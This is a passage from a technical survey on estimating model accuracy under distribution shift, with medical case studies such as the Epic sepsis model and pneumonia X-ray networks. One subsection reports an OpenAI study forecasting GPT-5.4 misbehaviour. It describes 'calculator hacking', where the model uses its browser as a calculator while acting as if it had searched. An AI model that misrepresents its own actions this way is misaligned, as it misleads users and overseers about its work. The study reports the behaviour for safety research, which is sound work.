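### Predicting from many models at once

Another approach starts from a regularity across models. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, plotted the source accuracy of many models against their target accuracy. On variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, on satellite images and on photos from wildlife cameras, the points lay close to a straight line, whatever the models' design, training time or amount of training data. The line is straightest after a probit transformation, which replaces each accuracy with the point on a standard normal curve that has that share of the area to its left:

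probit(target accuracy) = a · probit(source accuracy) + b

An engineer who knows a and b can calculate a new model's target accuracy from its source accuracy. Finding a and b this way requires target labels, but only to measure the accuracy of a few models.

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) removed that requirement in *Agreement-on-the-Line*. They measured how often two neural networks give the same answer, which takes no labels. When accuracy lay on a line, agreement did too, with nearly the same a and b. Suppose one pair of networks agrees on about 92% of S's patients and 80% of T's, and another pair on about 85% and 70%. The line through these two points has a = 0.86 and b = −0.37. A network with 90% accuracy at S should have about 77% accuracy at T.

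Instead of using target labels, this method assumes that agreement between networks falls along with accuracy. The pattern appears to be specific to neural networks, and Baek and colleagues presented it mainly as an observation. Networks can also agree because they share a mistake. In Johansson and colleagues' example with two measurements, networks that all learned the rule based on x1 would agree about every patient at both hospitals and be wrong about every patient at T.

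### Lines that slope the wrong way

Miller and colleagues reported weaker correlations for some artificial corruptions and for Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals. The correlation can even reverse, as a simple family of models shows. Suppose a sign on the X-ray gives the right diagnosis for 85% of patients at both hospitals, while the type of scanner gives it for 90% at S. Each model uses the scanner type for a randomly chosen fraction q of patients and the sign for the rest, so its accuracy at S is 85 + 5q percent.

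If the scanner is right for 88% of T's patients, accuracy at T is 85 + 3q percent, and the best model at S is also the best at T. If the scanner is right for only 40%, accuracy at T is 85 − 45q percent. The models still lie on a line, but the line slopes steeply down, and the best model at S is the worst at T.

Agreement would give some warning in the second case. If the two cues' mistakes are independent, a model that follows only the sign and one that follows only the scanner agree on about 78% of S's patients but only 43% of T's. But agreement on T would also be about 43% if the scanner were still right for 90% of T's patients and the sign for only 41%. The engineer would know that something had failed, but not which model to distrust.

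In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Lin and colleagues (2022) found several real data sets in which models with higher source accuracy tended to have lower target accuracy. They argue that earlier studies could have missed this pattern because of the models they compared. If researchers train all their models in the usual way and keep only those with high source accuracy, they may never see a model with somewhat lower source accuracy that does better on the target.

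Mistakes in the labels can have a similar effect. *Accuracy on the Wrong Line* (Sanyal, Hu et al., 2024) shows that noisy labels combined with many irrelevant features can turn the correlation negative. A network that fits every label, including the wrong ones, has to use irrelevant features. Those features may do little harm at the source, where they rarely affect other patients, but become harmful when their distribution changes. More training data did not solve the problem and could make it worse.

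*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) works out the conditions under which a shift can properly test whether a model relies on unstable cues, such as the scanner above. Under those conditions, source and target accuracy should not have a strong positive correlation. Most popular benchmarks do show one, so they probably lack the shifts that would lower the accuracy of a model that uses such cues. This criticism concerns the testing of robust training methods, but it also matters for accuracy estimation. If the benchmarks contain few shifts that reverse a cue, a linear relationship between source and target accuracy across them is weak evidence about a hospital where a cue does reverse.

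### Estimators published in 2026

Recent methods look for help beyond a single threshold. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, bring in a second opinion from CLIP or SigLIP, general-purpose models trained on images and their captions. Their method, FRAP, works as follows:

1. Rescale the general model's probabilities on the target images to resemble those of the model under test.
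2. Average the two models' probabilities for each image, giving more weight to the more confident model.
3. Score each image by how well the tested model's probabilities match this average.
4. Choose a threshold on source data as in ATC, and report the share of target images at or below it as the error.

*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) introduces MOVAL, a tool for data in which one class is much rarer than another, as is common with medical diagnoses. Networks tend to be overconfident when they predict a common class and underconfident when they predict a rare one, so a single correction to their confidence suits neither. MOVAL fits a separate correction for each predicted class and averages several measures of confidence. This also lets it estimate quantities other than accuracy, such as sensitivity and precision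 (the share of positive predictions that are correct).

A third method learns from how other models performed. In *Learning to Evaluate*, Pham, Huynh and colleagues (2026) generated millions of shifted images and database questions with known answers, and measured how a pool of reference models performed on them. Their MetaEvaluator uses these results to learn to predict accuracy from the distance between a model's internal representations of its training data and of the new data. For each new model, it adjusts a small set of numbers using labelled examples from the generated collection.

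| Method | What replaces the target labels | Average error, in points | Worst results |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRAP with CLIP | The blended predictions behave like true labels | 6.5 | 12.4 on handwritten digits, 11.4 on corrupted CIFAR-100 photos |
| MOVAL | Corrections fitted at the source still hold at the target | 3.1 for accuracy | 24.1 on average for precision |
| MetaEvaluator | New models and shifts resemble those in the pool | 3.7 to 3.8, or 4.7 for models that reveal only their text output | 7.5 when the pool covers less than a quarter of the tested designs |

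The MOVAL test most relevant to a hospital applied a skin-lesion classifier trained on one collection to seven others. MOVAL's estimates of accuracy were off by 3.9 points on average, compared with 8.3 for standard ATC and 20.8 for uncorrected confidence. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues used a different combination of confidence measures for each task and each quantity they estimated, so part of this gain may come from that choice. When a target contained only the two rarest of ten classes, correcting each class separately reduced the error in estimated accuracy from 27.0 points to 21.7, which is still far too large to be useful.

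FRAP depends less on its general model than its design suggests. When Li, Zhao and colleagues replaced that model's predictions with random ones, FRAP's average error rose only from 6.5 to 8.1 points, still slightly below ATC's 8.5 in the same tests. Treating CLIP's answers as the truth gave an error of 10.3 points. On handwritten digits, where FRAP did worst, using average confidence as the accuracy estimate gave an error of only 2 points.

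The new tests also make ATC look less reliable than it did in 2022. On corrupted CIFAR photos, Garg and colleagues had found errors of 4 to 5 points for ATC, but Li, Zhao and colleagues measured 14 to 20. The later tests included networks saved at different stages of training, which may explain much of the difference. Pham and colleagues found errors of 17 to 18 points on their own shifts. An estimator's error evidently depends on how the model was trained as well as on the shift, so a hospital can't assume that a published average applies to its own case.

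MetaEvaluator's low average error does not measure how well it handles changes in what the labels mean. Pham and colleagues altered lighting, materials, camera angles, backgrounds and context in their images, then discarded any image whose label no longer seemed to fit. The method therefore learns only from image shifts that preserve the labels, and has no examples of changes such as doctors redefining a diagnosis.

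### Population change mixed with data faults

The recorded inputs can change even when the patients have not. T's records could show more 60-year-olds because T treats more of them, or because its software enters 60 whenever an age is missing. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem with a model that predicts which customers will cancel a music subscription. Recorded listening can fall because customers listen less, which makes them more likely to cancel. It can also fall because a failed database join replaces their listening history with zeros, which does not make them more likely to cancel.

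The experiments compared two estimators. Importance weighting assumes that the customers changed. Optimal transport, as used here, matches each new record to an old labelled record and copies its label, which assumes that only the way the data was recorded changed. The table gives the error in the estimated F1 score, in points out of 100. F1 combines precision and sensitivity.

| What happened | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
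|---|---|---|---|
| Customers listened less | 12 | 1 | 41 |
| A join failed for half of the records | 9 | 16 | 5 |
| Both | 6 | 11 | 36 |

Each estimator works when its assumption holds. When the other cause is responsible, or both causes are present, it does worse than assuming that nothing has changed.

Leest and colleagues propose a remedy that uses information from outside the model's inputs. Engineers read the system's logs to find which faults occurred and how often, then reproduce those faults in old labelled records. They reweight the records to match the current customers on features the faults did not affect, and measure the model's performance on the reweighted records. In tests on twelve public data sets with artificial faults, the accuracy estimates were off by 1.6 to 1.7 points on average, compared with 3.3 to 3.4 points when assuming no change. The largest average error in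 their main results was 8.5 points, for the F1 score of the subscription model when its data were out of date.

The method assumes that the important faults show up in the logs, and that customers who match on the unaffected features are otherwise the same as before. In a simulated twelve-week deployment, it missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8. The fall occurred even without the added faults, and coincided with a near doubling of the cancellation rate.

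### Why these methods often work

The impossibility proofs don't conflict with these experiments, because a proof needs only one shift on which a given method fails, while the experimental results are averages over the shifts that researchers happened to collect. Those averages are a guide to natural shifts in general only if natural shifts have several properties that the proofs do not assume.

For these estimates to be reliable, labels would have to mean the same thing in the target data as in the source data. In many experiments they do, because researchers blur or darken a photo and keep its label. Of the 99 targets that Garg and colleagues used for ImageNet, 95 were artificial corruptions of this kind. If pneumonia were defined more broadly at T, the model's accuracy could change, but an estimate computed from the same images would not.

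Whatever makes the model wrong would also have to lower its confidence, in about the same proportion as at S. That is plausible for blur, noise and poor lighting, which make an image harder to tell apart from images of other classes. It is less plausible for a new subtype of disease that closely resembles a healthy lung, since the model may misclassify it with high confidence.

Methods based on lines also require that models differ mainly in general skill. If a model gains much of its accuracy at S from a cue that is misleading at T, the ranking of models can reverse.

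### How a user could judge their own shift

T's staff can look into some of these conditions. They can find out whether doctors at both hospitals use the same definition of pneumonia, whether T sees patients at an earlier stage, whether it has diseases that S never had, and whether its software fills in missing values. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues advise against relying on MOVAL's estimates alone if the labelling criteria or the patient population have changed. They designed MOVAL mainly for changes of scanner, imaging protocol or site.

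Unlabelled images can provide warnings. If several estimators give very different answers, as they did for the ten patients above, at least some of their assumptions are false. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues recommend manual review or extra labels when their confidence measures disagree, when the estimated class frequencies differ greatly from those at S, or when estimated performance falls below the required level. Baek and colleagues found that agreement tends to stop following the line when accuracy does, so widely scattered agreement is also a warning. A lack of warnings is less informative, because all these checks can miss a mistake that the models share.

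The most direct evidence comes from earlier shifts whose outcomes are known. Suppose the engineer applies an estimator to nine other hospitals with checked diagnoses, and its largest error is 6 points. If T is in effect a random draw from the same population of hospitals as those nine, the chance that the estimator's error at T exceeds 6 points is at most one in ten. But if the nine hospitals differ from S only in their scanners, the errors there are little guide to the error at a hospital with different diseases. In one of the BREEDS collections, ATC was off by an average of 4.2 points across 99 targets with familiar subtypes, and by 11.4 points when the subtypes were new.

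## What was found when deployed models were checked against real outcomes

Benchmarks such as Xiong and colleagues' eleven medical transfers withhold labels that somebody has already collected. In a field study, a hospital runs a model built elsewhere, finds out which patients had the disease, and compares the model's predictions with those outcomes. The results show what kind of shift occurred in use and whether anyone could have foreseen it from the inputs alone.

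### A sepsis model used by hundreds of hospitals

Sepsis is an extreme response to infection in which organs begin to fail. The Epic Sepsis Model, sold by the medical records company Epic Systems, scores each inpatient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score is high. Epic built it from more than 400,000 patient encounters in three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

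*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals in 2018 and 2019. The model's area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a random patient with sepsis has a higher score than a random patient without it, so guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect model would give 1.

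| Hospitalisations | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

Epic's sepsis model missed two thirds of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were for patients who had sepsis. In 183 of the cases it caught, the patient had not received antibiotics in time, so an alert might have helped. Epic's spokesperson, quoted by TechTarget, presented these as patients doctors might otherwise have missed.

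The fall in AUC may not be due to the change of hospital alone, because the label changed too. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. Wong, Otles and colleagues used a definition closer to that of Medicare and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and they excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the study's authors, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides defined sepsis differently. Some of the gap might therefore have appeared at Epic's own three health systems if someone had relabelled their patients using the Michigan definition.

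The model's performance depended heavily on when its scores were taken. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) reports that the model identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases. That figure fell to 63% when the evaluation used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% when it used only data from before they ordered a blood culture. The model's inputs included antibiotics, which doctors often order because they already suspect an infection.

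Michigan could have run the model silently and counted its alerts before relying on it. It would have found alerts for 6,971 hospitalisations, or 18%. The count would have been the same whether the model flagged all 2,552 sepsis cases and raised 4,419 false alarms, or flagged none and raised 6,971 false alarms. At best, the accuracy estimators in the previous section would have predicted how well the model matched Epic's definition of sepsis. A description of how Epic defined the label would have been a better warning than any number of unlabelled records.

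Alert counts can still reveal a sudden change in the patients. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared alerts before and during the COVID-19 pandemic. Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020 because there were too many. Nobody could tell from the count alone whether the extra alerts were false or more patients had sepsis.

### The revised sepsis model

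Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), the first version used the same coefficients everywhere, while the second is trained on each hospital's own past patients, using a clinical definition of sepsis called Sepsis-3. Epic thus used labelled cases from each target hospital instead of assuming that one set of coefficients suits them all.

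*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the updated model on 227,091 encounters at four health systems.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Encounters with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
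| Score cut-off that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of patients above the cut-off who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The old version was still running in the background, and its AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the four systems. This is clearer evidence of a shift than the 2021 comparison, because the model and the definition of sepsis were the same everywhere. Differences in sepsis prevalence alone cannot explain the range, because AUC does not change under label shift. The patients with sepsis, the patients without it, or both must have differed between the systems. Wong, Currey and colleagues suggest that sepsis that starts in hospital is harder to predict than sepsis already present on arrival, and that specialist centres see more complex patients.

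If Michigan had copied Emory's cut-off of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. Finding the right cut-off required outcome data.

The study probably makes the new model look better than it is. The model gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, so the analysis left out patients who developed sepsis before then. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, and counting them as missed lowers the share of cases the model caught there from 60% to about 42%. The alerts were also live, and an alert may prompt a doctor to order the cultures and antibiotics that Sepsis-3 uses to identify a suspected infection. Because all four systems had tuned the model on their own data, we cannot tell from the study how much of the benefit came from local training and how much from a better design. As of August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the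 new version, and more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

### X-rays that give away their hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied the problem of hospitals S and T using real images in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network in Indiana. They trained models on images from the first two sources and tested them on patients whose images were not used in training. The table gives the AUC.

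| Training images | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both, mixed | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Networks trained on data from either NIH or Mount Sinai had a clearly lower AUC when tested at the other hospital. They also did slightly worse in Indiana than at the hospital where they were trained, but Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so those differences could be due to chance.

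The best result in the table, 0.931, is misleading. The network trained on both hospitals did about as well on each hospital's patients as the network trained on that hospital alone. It did better on the mixed set because pneumonia was recorded in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images and 1.2% of NIH's. About 91% of the pneumonia images in the two collections came from Mount Sinai, and 80% of the images without pneumonia came from NIH. A rule that ignores the X-ray and ranks every Mount Sinai patient as more likely to have pneumonia than every NIH patient has an AUC of 0.861.

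A network can follow such a rule only if it can tell which hospital an image came from. Zech and colleagues trained another network to do this, and it correctly identified 99.95% of NIH's images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai's. One clue was a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right. Cropping out the token would not have hidden the source, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each sufficient to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

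To find out whether pneumonia networks exploit this, they built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In each set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the hospitals changed.

| Pneumonia at NIH | Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | AUC on the two training hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
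| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly a patient's hospital predicted the disease, the better the network did on the training hospitals and the worse it tended to do in Indiana. An engineer who compared the networks on held-out patients from the training hospitals would have chosen the one trained with the strongest link between hospital and disease, which did worst in Indiana.

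Unlabelled X-rays would have given plenty of warning here. A network could identify the hospital from an image almost without error, which implies an input distance d close to its maximum of 2, provided H is rich enough to contain similar rules. The usual bound on target error would therefore have guaranteed nothing. The images would also have ruled out label shift, because no mixture of Mount Sinai's ill and healthy patients would look like NIH's images. They would not have ruled out covariate shift, but only because the two hospitals' images hardly overlapped, as in the earlier example of scanners that stamp a code on each image.

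But the warning would have been much the same for every transfer, including the two to Indiana, where the loss was too small to establish. The images also could not have shown that the hospitals labelled pneumonia differently. Mount Sinai's labels came from software that counted a case as positive if the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than the other two used. Most of Mount Sinai's X-rays were also portable scans of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all of Indiana's were of outpatients. Sicker patients and looser labels both raise the recorded rate of pneumonia, and Zech and colleagues could not say how much each contributed.

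Similar problems can arise within one hospital. A network distinguished Mount Sinai's inpatients from its emergency patients without error, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the system stored the emergency images with black and white inverted. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images.

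### Splitting a loss into its causes

With outcomes from both settings, one can estimate how much of a model's loss of accuracy comes from new inputs and how much from a change in p(y|x). Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, propose a way to do it. Let r_S(x) be the model's average loss on source patients with input x, and r_T(x) the same for target patients. These can only be compared for inputs that occur in both settings, so the method introduces a shared population M, with density

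p_M(x) ∝ p_S(x) · p_T(x) / (p_S(x) + p_T(x))

This is large where an input is common in both settings and small where it is rare in either. The change in loss then splits into three parts:

E_T[r_T(x)] − E_S[r_S(x)] = (E_M[r_S(x)] − E_S[r_S(x)]) + E_M[r_T(x) − r_S(x)] + (E_T[r_T(x)] − E_M[r_T(x)])

The first and third parts change only the inputs, while the middle part changes only p(y|x) and is therefore zero under covariate shift.

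Suppose a model has these error rates:

| Patients | Share at S | Share at T | Error at S | Error at T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 50% | 0% | 2% | none seen |
| Adults under 70 | 50% | 50% | 6% | 10% |
| Adults of 70 or over | 0% | 50% | none seen | 20% |

The error is 4% at S and 15% at T. Only adults under 70 occur in both, so they make up M, where the error is 6% at S and 10% at T. The first part of the increase is 6 − 4 = 2 points, because S's easy cases are missing at T. The second is 10 − 6 = 4 points, because the same kind of patient is harder to diagnose correctly at T. The third is 15 − 10 = 5 points, because T also includes older patients.

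If the first part is large, Cai and colleagues say that reweighting the source data may be enough. If the second is large, they recommend collecting new labels from the target or extra features, and if the third is large, collecting labelled examples of the unfamiliar patients. In their example, a model that predicts whether people have a job was right 70% of the time in West Virginia, where it was trained, and 61% of the time in Maryland.

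To estimate the three parts, one trains a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs and uses its probabilities to reweight the labelled cases from each setting so that they resemble M. A source case gets a weight proportional to p_T(x) / (p_S(x) + p_T(x)), which cannot grow without bound as ordinary importance weights can.

The labels "input shift" and "p(y|x) shift" are partly a convention. In the example, nobody can know whether S's doctors would have recorded the same diagnoses for patients over 70, so the third part could hide a change in p(y|x). If the settings share no inputs, as with the raw X-rays above, the middle part has no meaning. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) uses a simpler two-way split, but this needs r_S(x) for every target input, and the example does not supply it for patients over 70. The paper mainly addresses another weakness of averages,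 which is that a modest overall loss can conceal a large loss in a subgroup, and it searches for such subgroups.

### Which shifts cause large losses in tables of data

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, applied this decomposition to models that predict from tables of US census and traffic data. They considered 169 pairs of source and target in which accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points. In 87% of these pairs, the change in p(y|x) accounted for more than half of the loss. (Their introduction gives the figure as 80%.)

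| Prediction task | Source and target | Accuracy lost, in points | Share from p(y\|x) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Moving house | Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi trips | New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Traffic accidents | California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
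| Public health insurance | 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income | Mostly young to mostly older Californians | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

Changes in the inputs dominated only in the last two rows. The researchers created the shift in the last row by resampling Californians by age, so the shift from 2010 to 2017 is the only natural one where input changes dominated.

R² measures how well a straight line predicts many models' target accuracies from their source accuracies, with 1 being a perfect fit. The line fits well in the two rows where input changes dominate, and poorly in the others. This limits the methods in the previous section that rely on this linear relationship.

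In the first row, the income model was right 81.7% of the time in California and 71.4% of the time in Puerto Rico. Only about 1 of the 10.3 points lost came from the change in inputs, so an engineer who assumed covariate shift and used importance weighting would probably have estimated the Puerto Rico accuracy at close to 80%.

Liu and colleagues suspect that missing features are the usual cause. When they added the census question on how well a person speaks English, the model's accuracy in California hardly changed, but the loss in Puerto Rico shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1. Covariate shift had been a poor assumption, and adding this feature made it a much better one. No one could have identified the missing question from the unlabelled census records.

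These results count against covariate shift, but they do not show how often label shift would have been the right assumption, because label shift also changes p(y|x) and can make the middle part large. Cai and colleagues note that running the same decomposition on the labels instead of the inputs can diagnose label shift, but the table reports only the decomposition on inputs.

These findings also don't carry over directly to images and text. Liu and colleagues expect p(y|x) to be more stable there, since a photo usually contains most of what a person needs to label it. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) also describes input shifts as dominant in vision and language. That seems right for photos of everyday objects but is less clear for X-rays labeled from written reports, as the looser standard at Mount Sinai showed.

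### A language model before and after release

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compared forecasts of a language model's misbehaviour with what happened in use. They work at OpenAI and forecast 20 kinds of misbehaviour for its model GPT-5.4:

1. Take recent ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model and cut each one off after a user's message.
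2. Let the new model write the next reply.
3. Have another model grade each reply for misbehaviour.
4. After release, apply the same grading to real conversations with the new model.

Across this and two earlier releases, forecast and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2.

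Overall, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate than assuming that each behaviour's rate would stay the same as for the previous model. For behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts had a smaller error than this assumption in 8 of 11 cases.

Williams and colleagues repeated the test after release with conversations from GPT-5.4's own users, and the largest errors remained. These errors came mostly from differences between the test set-up and the real product, such as how the model's tools behaved, rather than from a change in what users asked for. The model acted differently in the two settings given the same conversation, so p(y|x) had changed, where x is the conversation and y is whether the model misbehaves. Comparing users' messages from before and after release would not have revealed this.

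### Few sites, mostly failures, and tangled causes

The two hospital cases cover only a handful of health systems, too few to estimate how often each kind of shift occurs. They may also be unusually bad, because a hospital has less reason to publish when a model works as advertised. Wong, Currey and colleagues say that many health systems adopt sepsis tools without checking them. Published results do vary, though. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that the first Epic model's AUC in outside tests ranged from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83, the top of Epic's own range.

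The census and traffic results have a similar filter, since the 87% applies only to pairs that lost more than 8 points. An engineer can use that figure to judge what probably went wrong after a large loss in data of this kind, but not to estimate how likely a large loss is.

Several things usually change at once when a model moves to a new setting. Epic's development data and the Michigan study differed in the hospitals, the years, the definition of sepsis and the time at which scores counted. The most convincing comparisons held most of these fixed, such as Zech and colleagues' five training sets and the old sepsis model running in the background at four health systems. Even these comparisons depend on how hospitals record outcomes. Sepsis-3 labels require doctors to have ordered cultures and antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody treated is labeled as not having sepsis, and a model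 that missed the case is scored as correct.

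## What labelled target samples can settle

If a doctor diagnoses a few hundred of T's patients, T can measure how often a fixed model is wrong. But checking whether covariate shift holds may be impossible, however many patients the doctor diagnoses.

### Measuring a fixed model

T draws n patients at random, diagnoses them, and records the share that the model got right. If the model's true accuracy is p, this share has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). For large n it is approximately normal, so it lies within 1.96 standard deviations of p about 95% of the time. For an accuracy of 80% and a margin of 5 points,

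1.96 · √(0.8 × 0.2 / n) = 0.05, so n = 0.16 × (1.96 / 0.05)² ≈ 246

Hoeffding's inequality needs neither the normal approximation nor a guess at p:

Pr[ |share correct − p| ≥ 0.05 ] ≤ 2 · exp(−2n × 0.05²)

The right-hand side falls to 5% when n = ln(40) / 0.005, or 738. This is three times as many because the inequality has to hold for every accuracy and every sample size.

Neither calculation involves the source, the number of pixels or the kind of shift. Both require correct diagnoses and a random sample. Some quantities take more labels to measure. Only ill patients count towards sensitivity, so if 5% of T's patients are ill, finding 246 of them means diagnosing about 4,900 randomly chosen patients. Comparing many models also takes more labels. To measure L models to within 5 points simultaneously, Hoeffding's inequality requires ln(2L/0.05) / 0.005 labels. That is about 1,200 for ten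 models and 2,200 for the 1,350 candidates in Xiong and colleagues' brain-scan transfers, where at most 25 labels were available.

Unlabelled images can make the labels go further. Zou, Witten and Williamson (2026), in *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation*, correct an estimate from labelled cases using a second model's predictions. They apply this to measures such as sensitivity. For accuracy, the estimate would be

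share correct among labelled cases + ω · (agreement on all images − agreement on labelled images)

where agreement is how often the two models give the same diagnosis. If the labelled sample happens to contain unusually easy patients, agreement on it will tend to be unusually high, and the second term compensates. Zou and colleagues prove that with a suitable ω, which one can estimate from the data, the variance in large samples is never higher than with the labels alone, however poor the second model is. If the correlation between being right and agreeing with the second model is 0.5, and unlabelled images are plentiful, the variance falls by a quarter. The 246 labels are then worth about 328. This needs no assumption about how S and T are related, because the labelled cases come from T itself.

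### Thirty diagnoses and two candidates

In the rapid-test example, where 85% of T's patients test positive, label shift implied a prevalence of 90% and covariate shift 61%. Diagnosing 30 randomly chosen patients is enough to tell these two prevalences apart. T can reject covariate shift if 24 or more of the 30 are ill, and label shift otherwise. The chance that this rule rejects the wrong assumption is 2.2% if the prevalence is 61% and 2.6% if it is 90%.

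Suppose 27 are ill. That is strong evidence against covariate shift, but label shift may be false too. For example, T's test kits could come back positive for 85% of patients whether or not they are ill. With a prevalence of 90%, T would then have the same positive rate and expected number of ill patients (27) as under label shift, but the model y = x would be right about 78% of patients instead of 87%.

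Diagnosing only patients with negative results would expose the bad kits. In this group, 60% are ill under label shift and 90% are ill if the kits are worthless, so 30 diagnoses would probably be enough to distinguish the two cases. Because the rapid test has only two results, T can also check covariate shift directly by comparing the rate of illness after each result with the rate at S. But a match shows only that any difference is too small for the sample to detect.

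### Why covariate shift has no general test

An X-ray, or a score computed from one, can take far more than two values. Under covariate shift, the label y is independent of the domain given the input x, so once we know x, knowing which hospital the patient came from doesn't help us predict y. With diagnoses from both hospitals, we could pool the cases and test this.

Shah and Peters (2018) proved in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* that no conditional independence test is both valid and useful in general when x is continuous. If a test has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm for every distribution in which the independence holds, its chance of detecting any given violation is also at most 5%, however large the sample. This is no better than ignoring the data and raising an alarm at random 5% of the time.

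The proof hides information in the input. Suppose x is a score between 0 and 1, and p(y|x) differs between the hospitals. Suppose also that we adjust the ninth decimal digit of every score so that it is odd for S's patients and even for T's. The scores barely change, but each one now identifies its hospital, so knowing the hospital adds nothing and covariate shift holds. A test that ignores the ninth digit gives the same result on the adjusted scores as on the original ones. Since it may report a violation at most 5% of the time on the adjusted scores, it can do so no more often on the original ones, where p(y|x) does differ. A test could check the ninth digit, but there are countless other ways to hide the hospital's identity, and Shah and Peters show that any given test misses at least one of them.

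Covariate shift holds for the adjusted scores only because no score occurs at both hospitals, as with the alternating points in Ben-David and colleagues' impossibility proof. Labels therefore cannot refute the assumption, because a case where it holds trivially can look almost exactly like one where it fails.

Shah and Peters stated their theorem for continuous variables and remarked that only the conditioning variable, here x, has to be continuous. In *Minimax Optimal Conditional Independence Testing*, Neykov, Balakrishnan and Wasserman (2020) state a corollary for the case where the other two variables take finitely many values, such as a yes-or-no diagnosis and a choice of two hospitals. Digital X-rays are not strictly continuous, but if no two images are identical, an engineer still has no two patients with the same x to compare.

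Label shift is much easier to test. Under label shift, the input is independent of the domain given the label, so with two possible labels one can compare the ill patients in S with those in T, then do the same for the healthy patients.

### What smoothness makes possible

We can test for covariate shift if the probability of each label and the probability of coming from each domain change at a limited rate as x changes. Neykov and colleagues make this assumption, which rules out the hidden digits. Their test divides the range of x into bins and measures how strongly label and domain are associated within each bin.

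Without smoothness, comparing S and T within bins can be misleading. Suppose x is age and one bin covers patients aged 60 to 69. If S's patients in that bin are mostly 61 and T's are mostly 69, T's will be ill more often even if covariate shift holds exactly. Assuming a limit on how fast the chance of illness changes with age bounds this effect. Narrower bins reduce it further, but each contains fewer patients.

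For a single score between 0 and 1, the smallest violation that any test can reliably detect shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/5). Detecting a violation half as large therefore takes about 5.7 times as many cases, while halving the error in an estimated proportion takes four times as many. No sample can confirm the smoothness assumption at a scale finer than the gaps between its patients' scores.

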